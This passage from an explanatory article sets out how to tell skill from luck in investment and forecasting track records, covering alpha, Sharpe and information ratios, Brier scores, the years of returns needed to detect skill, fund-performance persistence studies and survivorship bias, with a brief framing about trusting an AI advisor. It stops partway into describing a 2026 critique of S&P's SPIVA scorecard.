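# Telling skill from luck in investment and forecasting records, and what it means for trusting an AI advisor

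## What a track record is and how luck enters it

A track record is a list of past results that people use to judge how well a person or system will do next. Savers choose fund managers by their records, and companies and governments choose forecasters the same way. This works well when chance has little effect on results, as in chess, where a few games are enough to tell a master from a beginner. But chance has a large effect on investment and forecasting results, so someone with no skill can have an excellent record.

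Suppose that 1,000 managers have no skill, and that each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. About 500 will beat it in the first year, about 250 in both of the first two years, and about 31 in all of the first five (1,000 ÷ 2⁵ = 31.25). Many clients would take those 31 records as proof of skill. The number of streaks produced by chance grows with the number of managers. The finance professor Brad Barber explains in Fortune's *Luck vs. skill* (2014) that among 2,000 mutual funds, chance alone would produce 125 four-year winning streaks and about two ten-year ones.

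In a 1984 talk at Columbia Business School, *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*, the investor Warren Buffett imagined 225 million Americans calling a coin flip every morning, with the losers dropping out. After 20 days, about 215 people have called 20 flips in a row, and in his story some of them write books about their method. Buffett did not think luck explained the success of the real investors he went on to praise, partly because he had picked them out long before, rather than searching thousands of records for the best. This matters because, if each year is a coin flip, a manager named in advance has a 1 in 32 chance of winning five years running, but at least one of 1,000 managers is almost certain to do so.

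### Skill, luck and what can be seen

Here, skill means an expected result better than the benchmark's. The benchmark is the passive alternative, such as a fund that holds the whole market. The expected result is the average a manager would get if the same years could repeat many times, with different surprises each time. Luck is the difference between the actual result and the expected one, and it can be good or bad.

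John Cochrane's *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* put this in one line, with the return measured against the benchmark:

return in a year = skill + luck

We can observe only the left side, but we can also see how much the returns vary from year to year, which limits how much luck the average could contain. Cochrane imagines a manager who earns exactly 5% every year. With no variation there is no room for luck, so a very short record would be enough to show skill. Real returns vary a lot, which leaves more room for luck.

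### Records of returns

An investor's record is a series of returns. Comparing it directly with the market's returns can mislead, because risky portfolios earn more on average than safe ones, so a manager can get ahead just by taking more risk. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, dealt with this by fitting a line to each fund's returns:

fund return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return) + error

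Beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting the part that comes from the fund's exposure to the market. Someone who bought shares at random and held them should expect an alpha of zero.

Suppose a fund with a beta of 1.25 earned 11% a year on average while the market earned 8% and cash earned 2%. Anyone could have had the same market exposure by borrowing 25 cents at the cash rate for every dollar of savings and putting it all in an index fund. That would have earned 2 + 1.25 × 6 = 9.5%. The fund's alpha is the remaining 1.5%, half of its three-point lead over the market. Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that borrowing to buy the index takes no skill, and it doesn't justify a manager's fee.

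An investor can follow a simple rule to hold not just the market but also shares in small companies, "value" shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts, or "momentum" shares that have recently risen. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore use versions of the regression with extra terms for size, value and momentum. The fund's slope on each term is its factor exposure. Together the slopes describe a passive portfolio that copies the fund's style, and alpha becomes the fund's average return above that portfolio's.

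Choosing which styles to include in the benchmark is partly a matter of judgment, and the choice affects who appears to have skill. A value fund may have a substantial alpha against the market alone and none once the benchmark includes value. Yet the manager still provided something to a client who had never heard of value investing. Cochrane and Moskowitz give a harder case, in which a manager buys only an S&P 500 fund and raises or lowers the amount according to a public signal that works. Against a benchmark that copies the changing exposure, this manager has no alpha. The manager would object that knowing when to change the exposure is the skill. Jensen's regression, which uses a single beta, counts such timing as alpha but slightly overstates it, because successful timing pushes the estimate of beta down and the estimate of alpha up.

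Two common ratios compare a return with its variability. Each takes the average yearly return above a baseline and divides it by the standard deviation of that excess, which is roughly the typical distance of one year's result from the average. The baseline is cash for the Sharpe ratio and the benchmark for the information ratio.

Suppose the market's yearly standard deviation is 16%, and the example fund's own choices add independent swings of 6%. The fund's Sharpe ratio is then about 0.43, against 0.38 for the market. Its information ratio is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25 if the benchmark is the passive portfolio with the same beta, but about 0.42 over the same years if the benchmark is the plain market index. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, warns that these two versions can differ widely and that investors need to know which one they are looking at. Kidd also reports that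 one well-known textbook rated an information ratio of 0.5 as good and 1.0 as exceptional, while the profession generally regards even 0.2 or 0.3 as superior. A high ratio doesn't show whether strategy or a lucky surprise produced it.

### Records of forecasts

A forecaster's record is a set of probabilities and the outcomes that followed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the usual measure, the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

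| Forecast | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% that it will rain tomorrow | It rained | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% that a bill will pass this year | It did not pass | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 90% that a merger will close by June | It fell through | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The average here is 0.31, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses the same form of the score. Someone who knew nothing could say 50% to every question and score 0.25, so a single confident miss has left this forecaster with a worse score than that.

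Scores from different sources may use different scales. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2, twice the figures above. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which scores forecasts of a football match, halves the sum and reverses its sign, so that higher scores are better.

Forecasts need a benchmark too. Brier scored ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times, and they got 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, but nobody knew the 30% in advance. A forecaster who relied on a long-run rate of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44. The gap between 0.19 and the scores of these constant forecasts is the part of the record that could be skill.

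Squaring the gap encourages forecasters to report what they believe. A simpler rule would award the probability given to the correct answer. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a site that runs forecasting contests, explains that this rule is not "proper", meaning that honest forecasts do not always earn the best expected score. Consider someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance. Under the simple rule, the honest answer earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.70, so exaggerating scores higher. Under the Brier score, the honest answer has an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty has one of 0.30.

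Luck always moves the score on a single question above or below the expected 0.21. Even if 70% is exactly the right probability, the forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

### Why the noise shrinks slowly

Averaging many results reduces the noise because good and bad surprises partly cancel. If one result has a standard deviation of σ, and the results are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The sum of n results has a variance of nσ², hence a standard deviation of σ√n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves

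standard error = σ / √n

The standard error is the typical distance between the average result in a record and the true expected result. It halves when the record is four times as long and falls to a tenth when it is a hundred times as long.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces the formula to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1730 and describes mistakes people made because they didn't know it. For centuries, English inspectors weighed new coins in batches, perhaps 100 at a time, and allowed each batch 100 times the error they allowed one coin. They should have allowed only ten times, and the excess gave people at the mint an opportunity to pocket gold. Wainer's other examples concern small samples. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest, because one case more or less moves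 a small county from one end of the list to the other. Managers with short records will likewise crowd both the top and the bottom of a ranking by average return.

Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which makes records of different lengths comparable. Suppose the example fund's 1.5% alpha comes from four years of returns. Its standard error is 6 ÷ √4 = 3%, and its t-statistic is 0.5. If the same alpha comes from sixteen years, the standard error is 1.5% and the t-statistic is 1. The t-statistic equals the information ratio times the square root of the number of years when both use the same benchmark. A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely to be chance. Cochrane and Moskowitz note that about 2.5% of funds without any skill would exceed 1.96 by luck, which is 25 of the 1,000 managers. A t-statistic of 1 is much weaker evidence,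 since about one unskilled fund in six would reach it.

People with skill can also fail to clear the bar. A test's power is the chance that it detects skill of a given size when it is there. *Statistics Done Wrong* (Reinhart, 2015) explains power with a coin. A fair coin flipped 100 times gives between 40 and 60 heads 95% of the time, so a result outside that range counts as evidence that the coin is rigged. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time falls outside the range in slightly less than half of such trials. If the example fund's true alpha is 1.5%, it has only about one chance in six of reaching a t-statistic of 2 after sixteen years.

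The same rule applies to forecasts. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Brier Score* points out that a forecaster whose true average is 0.21 can score 0.16 over 30 questions by luck. A forecaster who always says 70%, about events that happen 70% of the time, has that true average. The standard deviation of their score on one question is about 0.18, so the standard error over 30 questions is about 0.033. A score of 0.16 is one and a half standard errors better than their true average, and they would do that well or better in roughly one such contest in thirteen. Over 120 questions the standard error is half as large, and the same score would be a rare fluke.

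All of this counts *independent* results, and a long record may contain few of them. Suppose 100 people in Buffett's coin contest copy the calls of one persuasive leader. If the leader survives 20 flips, so do the followers, and an observer who counts 100 successes is counting the leader's success 100 times. Fifty forecasts about a single election have the same problem, as do five growth funds in a good year for growth shares. The effective number of observations is the number of independent results that would provide as much evidence as the whole set.

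Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly does not make it easier to tell skill from luck. Ten years of returns contain 120 months, but the average monthly alpha is a twelfth of the yearly one and the monthly standard deviation is smaller only by a factor of √12, so the t-statistic is the same. An investor who holds the same sort of portfolio mostly has to wait for more years of returns, whereas a forecaster can add to a record by answering more questions this year.

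### Skill before and after fees

A skilled manager may still be a poor choice for a client. If the example fund's 1.5% alpha is measured before a 1% annual fee, the client keeps 0.5%. With a 2% fee, the client would do better in the index. Fama and French therefore run their tests on both net and gross returns. They use net returns, after fees and expenses, to test whether a manager has enough skill to cover the costs. Using gross returns, with those expenses added back, comes closer to testing whether the manager has any skill. But gross returns are still reduced by trading costs, which researchers cannot reliably add back because funds do not report them.

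Costs matter so much because managers mostly profit at one another's expense. William Sharpe argued in 1991 that because investors together own the whole market, the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the average passive dollar before costs, and less after costs. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the two are equal before costs only if the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, so even passive investors have to trade. Active managers as a group can therefore do better than Sharpe's argument allows, but this doesn't show that any particular manager has skill.

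Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, reject alpha as a measure of skill, whether calculated before or after fees. Clients add money to a good manager's fund until it is too large to earn much extra, so alpha after fees tends toward zero however able the manager is. Alpha before fees doesn't account for the size of the fund. An alpha of 1% on $10 billion is worth $100 million, while 10% on $1 million is worth $100,000. They prefer value added, which is the return above the benchmark before fees multiplied by the money under management. By their figures, Peter Lynch's alpha at Fidelity's Magellan fund fell from 2% a month in his first five years to 0.2% a month in his last five. The fund had meanwhile grown from about $40 million to over $10 billion, and the value he added each month rose from less than $1 million to more than $20 million. Someone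 deciding where to put savings should still look at the return after fees, but judging whose judgment to trust requires the return before fees and the size of the fund.

When people act on the forecasts or recommendations of an AI system (an AI advisor), they are trusting its judgment. A user may ask one how to invest a pension for thirty years, or whether a flood barrier will have been worth its cost by 2060. The system may already have answered thousands of questions that resolved within weeks, but it may have no results on questions like the user's. The user still has to decide now how far to rely on it.

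## The case that decades of returns are needed

The strictest view of track records in finance is that a manager needs decades of returns to show skill, and that most careers are too short. People who hold this view can accept that skilled managers exist, but they argue that even a very good one adds only a few percentage points a year, while luck moves a single year's return by far more.

### How many years

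A record's t-statistic equals its information ratio times the square root of its length in years. Solving for the length gives

years needed = (t / information ratio)²

Because of the square, a manager with half the information ratio needs a record four times as long.

In *Five Things I Know about Investing*, the finance professor Kenneth French imagines that the world's greatest hedge fund manager has an expected alpha of 5% a year after fees. Her fund is about as volatile as shares, with a yearly standard deviation of 20%. Her information ratio is therefore 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, and she needs (2 ÷ 0.25)² = 64 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, which is longer than a typical career. An extra 5% a year would still make a large difference to her clients, since over thirty years $1 grows to less than $8 at 7% a year and to about $30 at 12%.

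Skill is hard to detect in this example partly because the manager has no benchmark. French points out that hedge funds rarely track one, so all of the fund's unexpected return counts as noise. Suppose instead that market movements account for three quarters of the variance in her returns. Subtracting them reduces the variance from 400 to 100 and the standard deviation from 20% to 10%. Her information ratio rises to 0.5, and the years of returns needed fall from 64 to 16. The University of California Academic Senate's *Evaluating UCRP Investment Returns* (2009), a statement about the university's pension plan, also gives 16 years for a good manager with a ratio of 0.5. The ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 that Kidd mentioned require 100 and 44 years.

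Luck can hide even the advantage of shares over cash, which most economists believe in. On the podcast Rational Reminder, French described an experiment in which he and Eugene Fama simulated 100,000 twenty-year periods by drawing months at random from US market history. Shares beat cash on average in the real months, which ran from 1963 to 2016, but cash still beat shares in almost 8% of the simulated periods.

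### Allowing for bad luck

Even the 16 and 64 years are too short to recognize a skilled manager with reasonable confidence. A record's t-statistic varies by luck around its expected value, with a standard deviation of about 1. After 16 years, a manager with a true information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2, so the manager has only about a 50% chance of reaching the threshold of 2.

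To raise that chance to 80%, the expected t-statistic has to be well above the bar. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above the point that is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The expected t-statistic must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, and

years needed for 80% power = (2.8 / information ratio)²

| True information ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 (about 50% power) | Years for 80% power | Chance of reaching 2 within a ten-year record |
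|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 125 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 | 34% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 88% |

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring statistical power among five recurring pitfalls in using the Sharpe ratio. Clients often judge managers on much less evidence than the table requires. French writes that some institutional investors look at three to five years of returns and fire managers who are unlucky in the next few. Over any five years, his imaginary great manager has only about one chance in thirteen of reaching a t-statistic of 2. She has about a 29% chance of a negative average alpha, and therefore of being fired by a board that dismisses everyone who is behind after five years.

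IFA, a firm that sells index-fund portfolios, calculated an even longer time of 153 years. It applied the formula to the average "winning" fund over twenty years, which had an alpha of 1.04% and a standard deviation of 6.44%. The firm profits when savers give up on active managers, but its arithmetic is correct. The alpha it used probably overstates the winning funds' skill, because luck helps decide which funds end up among the winners.

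Ramasastry Ambarish and Lester Seigel reached an even longer estimate in "Time is the Essence". They calculated that it takes up to 175 years to tell a manager's skill from luck in the equity markets, according to the journalist Merryn Somerset Webb in *Fund manager performance*. Somerset Webb does not give their assumptions, which greatly affect the result. The figure is best read as applying to a manager with a small advantage. With a required t-statistic of 2, 175 years corresponds to an information ratio of about 0.15, such as that of a manager who beat the benchmark by 0.9% a year with a standard deviation of 6%. Ambarish and Seigel may have used a different test, and "up to" implies that other assumptions gave shorter times.

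### Lopsided returns and fat tails

The formula so far treats the standard deviation as known and luck as following a normal curve. Many strategies, however, earn small, steady gains and occasionally suffer a large loss. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, allow for this with what they call the minimum track record length. It is the number of observations a record needs before its Sharpe ratio is significantly higher than a chosen threshold:

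minimum length = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) / 4) × SR²] × (Z / (SR − SR*))²

- SR is the observed Sharpe ratio *per period*. With monthly returns, a yearly ratio of 2 becomes 2 ÷ √12 = 0.577.
- SR* is the threshold, on the same scale. A threshold of zero tests whether the strategy earns anything above cash.
- Z depends on the confidence level. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95%, which looks only for results that are too good to be luck.
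- γ₃ is the skewness of the returns. It is zero if they are symmetrical and negative if the largest surprises are mostly losses.
- γ₄ is the kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are, meaning how common extreme results are. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3.

The final factor is the years-needed formula with Z as the bar and the margin over the threshold replacing the information ratio. The term in square brackets corrects for the shape of the return distribution and for estimating the standard deviation from the same record.

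López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, a set of slides, works out how long a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 needs to show that its true ratio is above 1. The final factor is (1.645 ÷ 0.289)², or about 32.5, whatever the shape of the returns. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

| | Normal returns | Skewness −0.72, kurtosis 5.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness term | 0 | 0.416 |
| Kurtosis term | 0.167 | 0.398 |
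| Square bracket | 1.167 | 1.814 |
| Minimum length in months | 38.9 | 59.9 |
| Minimum length in years | 3.24 | 4.99 |

The lopsided fund needs a record more than 50% longer because a period that happens to contain few large losses both overstates its average return and understates its standard deviation. Both errors raise the Sharpe ratio, so it is less reliable than the same ratio from a fund with symmetrical returns. Fat tails add to the problem because a few extreme months largely determine the estimated standard deviation.

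The correction is much smaller for ordinary managers because the formula multiplies skewness by the Sharpe ratio and the kurtosis term by the square of that ratio, so both effects shrink when the ratio is low. A fund with a yearly ratio of 0.5 needs 11.0 years to show that it beats cash if its returns are normal, and 12.3 years if they have the same skewness and kurtosis as above. The earlier examples take so long because the advantages are small, and the shape of the returns adds comparatively little.

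The choice of threshold can matter more. López de Prado applies the formula to an index of hedge funds that trade convertible bonds, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.875. It takes 7.3 years of returns to show that the index's true ratio is above zero, but 39 years to show that it is above 0.5. Zero is an easy threshold, since anyone who holds the market can expect to beat cash in the long run.

The minimum length applies to a ratio already observed and includes no allowance for bad luck. With normal returns and daily data, an observed ratio of 1 is significantly above zero at 95% confidence after 2.7 years. To have an 80% chance of passing the same test, a manager with a *true* ratio of 1 needs about 6.2 years. Passing doesn't mean that the manager has a 95% chance of being skilled. ADIA Lab's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists this confusion among the major problems with how people use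 the ratio. The true chance depends partly on how common skill is among managers, which no one can learn from a single record.

Sources disagree about how widely the formula applies. *The Sharp Razor* presents the underlying result as valid even when one month's return is correlated with the next, while *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes the same correction as accounting for skewness and kurtosis but not for correlation over time. The second description is safer, because if good months tend to follow good months, each new month adds less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between neighboring months, fading over longer gaps, twelve months are worth about eight independent ones, so the record has to be about 50% longer to provide the same evidence. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives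 a version for returns whose calm and turbulent periods come in clusters. None of these adjustments corrects for the number of strategies someone tried before presenting the best one, which requires a separate calculation.

### Measuring returns more often

Daily and monthly returns add almost nothing to the evidence of skill. The University of California Academic Senate explains that the average growth rate over any period depends only on the portfolio's value at the start and end. If $100 grows to $206 in ten years, it has grown 7.5% a year, whatever happened in between. For the same reason, moving a ten-year window by a few months can reverse the ranking of two managers.

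The statement gives the example of a portfolio that earned 7.5% a year for ten years with a daily standard deviation of 0.7%, about that of a mix of 70% shares and 30% short-term government securities. Even with all 2,500 daily returns, the 95% confidence interval for the true expected return runs from 0.25% to 15.3% a year, so the manager could be "a total turkey" who was lucky or "a total genius" who was unlucky. The range would be narrower if the calculation used the portfolio's return relative to a suitable benchmark instead of its whole return.

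Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, shows why frequent data help with one estimate and not the other. If σ is the yearly standard deviation, h the number of years and n the number of observations, then

variance of the estimated average return = σ² / h

variance of the estimated σ² ≈ 2σ⁴ / n

The number of observations appears only in the second line. More frequent data improve the estimate of volatility because they show large daily moves in either direction. Merton calculates that the typical error in the estimated variance is about nineteen times as large with yearly data as with daily data from the same years.

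Merton's data covered 52 years of US market returns, from 1926 to 1978, with a yearly standard deviation of 20.4%. The standard error of the average return was therefore about 20.4 ÷ √52 = 2.8 percentage points. Even if the market's expected return never changed, it was still uncertain by several percentage points after 52 years.

In López de Prado's tables, a fund with normally distributed returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 11.02 years of monthly data to show that it beats cash, or 10.83 years of daily data. Sampling more often could not bring this below (1.645 ÷ 0.5)² = 10.82 years. Daily returns can still help indirectly, because they give a more precise estimate of how a fund moves with the market, which lets an analyst subtract more of the noise.

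### Faster traders and higher ratios

More *decisions* do help, as long as they are independent. Suppose each bet has an expected profit equal to one twentieth of its standard deviation. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 then takes (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,600 bets. A manager who makes 20 independent bets a year needs 80 years, while a trader who makes 1,000 needs about 19 months. Although both have the same skill on each bet, the trader's yearly information ratio is about 1.6 and the manager's is about 0.22.

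The strict view is therefore much weaker for fast trading, where a high ratio can be detected within months. In López de Prado's tables, a fund with an observed yearly Sharpe ratio of 3 needs six months of monthly returns to show that it beats cash, or about ten months if its returns have the skewness and fat tails of the earlier example. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) suggests that true yearly ratios are unlikely to be much above 2.5. At 2.5, the (2.8 / information ratio)² rule gives 80% power after fifteen months.

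Most savers can't use this shortcut, because the funds open to them seldom have such ratios. In the *Rational Reminder* interview, French agreed that Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, raised as a possible example of extraordinary performance, had closed to outside investors. French added that money floods into other funds at the first hint of success, well before the evidence is convincing, so clients who wait for proof may miss the opportunity.

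### Skill that changes

The years-needed formula assumes that skill stays constant while the evidence accumulates, which is hard to believe over 64 years. A fund will replace its managers and analysts, competitors will copy its methods, and success may make it too large to trade as it once did, which happened to Lynch's Magellan fund. According to the University of California statement, comparisons are harder because managers' expected returns and risks are "moving targets."

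A longer record can be weaker evidence of skill than a shorter one. Suppose a manager has an information ratio of 0.5 for eight years and then loses all skill. The expected t-statistic is 0.5 × √8 = 1.41 after eight years. After sixteen years, the average ratio has fallen to 0.25 and the expected t-statistic to 1. That average understates the manager's earlier skill, but a new client who relies on it will still expect too much because the skill is gone.

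CFA Institute (2011) summarizes a simulation in which an algorithm, acting as a pension plan's investment officer, divided the plan's money among managers whose skill varied over time. Five years was the most appropriate period for assessing the managers, although replacing them slowly was more profitable than replacing them frequently. The best period presumably depends on how fast skill changes in the simulation, so five years is not a general rule.

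The five-year and 64-year figures can both be right because they measure different things. The simulated plan had to give its money to some manager, and even weak evidence can improve a choice between otherwise similar candidates. French's 64 years is the time needed to show with confidence that a manager more than covers her costs. That stricter standard makes sense for a saver who can buy a cheap index fund instead, because the average active manager loses to the index after costs.

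How much a saver should rely on a five- or ten-year record depends on how long skill usually lasts. One manager's returns are too noisy to show this, but researchers can combine thousands of funds and check whether the winners of one period beat the average in the next.

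## Whether winning funds keep winning

Skill should carry over from one period to the next, but luck does not. To test for skill, researchers rank funds by their results in one period, divide them into groups such as tenths or quarters, and record how each group does in a separate, later period. If the ranking reflects only luck, all the groups should do equally well afterwards. If some managers have lasting skill, the earlier winners should stay ahead, a pattern economists call persistence.

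Even if some funds are more skilled than others, past winners would have only a small lead in later years. Suppose that funds' true alphas have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that luck adds a yearly standard deviation of 6 points. The top tenth in any one year will have beaten the average fund by about 10.7 points, mostly through luck, and their expected lead the next year is only 0.3 points. Ranking funds on five years of returns raises the expected lead to 0.6 points. If each tenth contained 50 funds with independent luck and the test ran for thirty years, the standard error of a group's average would be about 0.15 points, so a 0.3-point lead would be barely detectable. A lead of several points would be too large for these differences in skill to explain, and would suggest that something else carries over from one year to the next.

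### Jensen's and Carhart's funds

Jensen began with the simpler question of whether more funds had beaten the benchmark than luck would produce. The sample was 115 US funds, each with 10 to 20 years of annual returns between 1945 and 1964. Their average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses and −0.4% before them. Only three funds had a significantly positive alpha after expenses, fewer than the five or six expected from luck alone. Jensen used funds that had data for 1955 to 1964, so any that closed before the end of that period are missing, which probably made the industry look better than it was.

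This test measured alpha, not persistence, since it did not compare one period with another. Jensen made that comparison in a 1969 paper and found that good results in one period did not predict good results in the next. By the early 1990s, however, several researchers had found that good results did persist, at least for a year or so, and some attributed this to managers with "hot hands".

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, attributed most of this effect to causes other than stock-picking skill. The data covered 1,892 US equity funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third that had closed by the end of that period. Every January, Carhart sorted the funds into tenths by their previous year's return and tracked each tenth for twelve months. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about 24 percentage points in the ranking year and about 8 points in the year after.

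Carhart then estimated how much of the 8 points came from the funds' factor exposures and costs:

| Source of the gap between the top and bottom tenths | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Exposure to size, value and momentum | 4.6 |
| Fund expenses | 0.7 |
| Trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | about 1.7 |

Momentum explained the largest part of the persistence. Shares that had risen over the past year tended to keep rising for a while. A fund that happened to own many of them finished near the top of the ranking and still owned them at the start of the next year. Carhart argues that most of these funds had not chosen a momentum strategy, because the funds that did seem to follow one earned no more than others after costs. The advantage also faded quickly. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out within a year. After that year, average returns hardly differed between the tenths,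 except that the worst funds continued to do badly.

Almost all of the unexplained gap came from those worst funds. Carhart could account for all but 0.1 of the 5.4-point difference between the top tenth and the second-lowest tenth. Funds in the bottom tenth charged an average of 1.92% a year, compared with 1.22% in the tenth above, but they fell short by about twice what their expenses and estimated trading costs would explain. They were small, averaging $50 million to $80 million in assets, and investors could rarely bet against them. A saver could still avoid them, which makes this the paper's most useful result for anyone choosing a fund.

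A single year's return is a noisy measure of skill, so Carhart also ranked funds on three years of alpha. The top tenth then earned an alpha of 0.02% a month after costs, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the bottom tenth had an alpha of −0.43% a month. A fund in the top tenth had a 17% chance of being there again in a later period, against 10% by luck. These results are slight evidence of skill, since most funds lost about as much as they cost to run while the best earned their costs back. But Carhart used the same model to rank the funds and to judge them afterwards. If the model leaves out an investment style that earns high returns, funds with that style will have a high alpha in both periods without any skill.

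Even the persistence that Carhart did find may be limited to the years he studied. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated his test on the original data and then on later years, where the persistence disappeared.

### What the current scorecards count

The best-known current figures are in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues), which follows the winners of one calendar year and counts how many stay among the winners in *every* later year. If rankings were random, a fund in the top quarter would have a 1 in 4 chance of staying there for one more year, 1 in 16 for two years and 1 in 256 for four.

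| Funds | Winners at the start | Further years | Stayed throughout | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-cap, top quarter of 2023 | 173 | 2 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
| Large-cap, top half of 2023 | 338 | 2 | 49.4% | 25% |
| Small-cap, top quarter of 2023 | 128 | 2 | 17.2% | 6.25% |
| Large-cap, top quarter of 2021 | 164 | 4 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Large-cap, top half of 2021 | 334 | 4 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Small-cap, top quarter of 2021 | 124 | 4 | 2.4% | 0.4% |

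The upper rows look like strong evidence of skill. The five-year zero for large-cap funds means very little, because luck alone would leave fewer than one of the 164 funds in the top quarter for four more years. Ganti and colleagues call the five-year results "bleak", but three of the 469 funds across S&P's four size categories stayed in the top quarter, and luck would leave about two. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found no such fund among the winners of 2020, which is also unsurprising.

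Comparing tests of the same length is more informative. Of the 173 large-cap winners of 2023, 50 stayed in the top quarter for two further years, compared with the 11 expected from luck. None of the 164 winners of 2021 did, compared with an expected 10. The previous year's edition shows that none of the 2022 winners did either. Managers are very unlikely to have had no skill in two of these tests and a great deal in the third. Luck that was independent from fund to fund can't explain the results either, since 50 is far too many and zero is far too few.

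Several good years for one investment style would explain both. Shares in the largest technology companies fell sharply in 2022, led the market in 2023 and stayed strong afterwards. A fund with a lot of money in them would tend to do badly in 2022 and well in each of the next three years. The large-cap counts fit this pattern. Of the 196 funds that were above the median in both 2021 and 2022, only 23 were still above it in 2023, compared with the 98 expected from luck. ThinkAdvisor's *How the 10 Biggest Active Funds Performed in 2025* (2025) reports that the ten biggest active funds all beat their peers that year, and that the continued strength of seven giant technology companies helped large funds.

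S&P's comparisons of longer periods show the same reversals. Among large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% reached the top quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of the earlier top quarter stayed there. Among small-cap funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020, 58% fell to the bottom quarter over the next five years, while none of the earlier bottom quarter stayed there. A change in which investment style earned the best returns would turn losers into winners in this way, whereas skill would make winners repeat and luck would mix the groups evenly.

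The link to style is an inference, because the scorecard compares returns within size categories and does not subtract factor exposures as Carhart did. If the inference is right, the 50 repeat winners of 2023–2025 largely made the same bet and amount to far fewer than 50 independent observations. Both the 29% and the 0% would then be little evidence about skill.

Bond funds repeated their success more often. In S&P's four bond categories, 7 of the 137 top-quarter funds of 2021 stayed in the top quarter in each of the next four years, while luck alone would produce an average of about 0.5. Among high-yield funds, which lend to riskier companies, 18 of the 38 in the top quarter for 2016–2020 were there again for 2021–2025. Skill could explain this, but bond funds also differ in how much they charge and how much credit risk they take, and these differences can keep the same funds on top for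 years.

### Funds that disappear

Any count of funds that keep winning depends on how the researcher treats funds that close. Funds that close or merge into another have usually done poorly. Over five years, 23% of the bottom quarter of US equity funds in S&P's data closed or merged, compared with 10% of the top quarter.

Leaving out funds that have closed overstates the industry's average return. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, estimated the overstatement at 0.43% a year in five-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The error is larger in longer samples because more funds have had time to close.

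Leaving closed funds out of the data can also hide persistence. Suppose that 100 funds do badly in the first period, and in the second, 60 do badly again and 40 recover. If 20 of the 60 close and the researcher drops them, 80 funds remain, and half of those recovered. The losers then seem to have had an even chance of recovering, although most of them did badly again. Carhart found that the omission did make persistence look weaker in the fund data. Whether it hides persistence or exaggerates it depends on why funds close. If one very bad year were enough to close a fund, the remaining risky funds would be those that had avoided such a year, and they could look like repeat winners.

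Keeping closed funds in the count avoids these errors but lowers the share of winners that would repeat by chance. S&P uses 50% as the benchmark for the share of top-half funds that repeat over two five-year periods, and reports that all equity categories fell well short. Of the top-half large-cap funds, 39.6% stayed in the top half, 34.9% fell to the bottom half, and the other 25.5% could not repeat because they closed, merged or changed style. Among the 237 funds still in the category, 126 (53%) stayed in the top half, about one standard error above an even split. Large-cap winners therefore did about as well as chance would predict.

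The same correction for funds that leave cannot bring every category up to an even split. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* reports that only 16% of 408 top-half global equity funds were in the top half again over the next five years. For half of the remaining funds to have repeated, about two thirds of the 408 would have had to leave the category.

Closed funds are also part of a dispute over SPIVA, S&P's companion scorecard, which counts how many active funds fall behind an index. In May 2026, the finance professors Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley published a study arguing that SPIVA understates how well active funds do. They made three changes:

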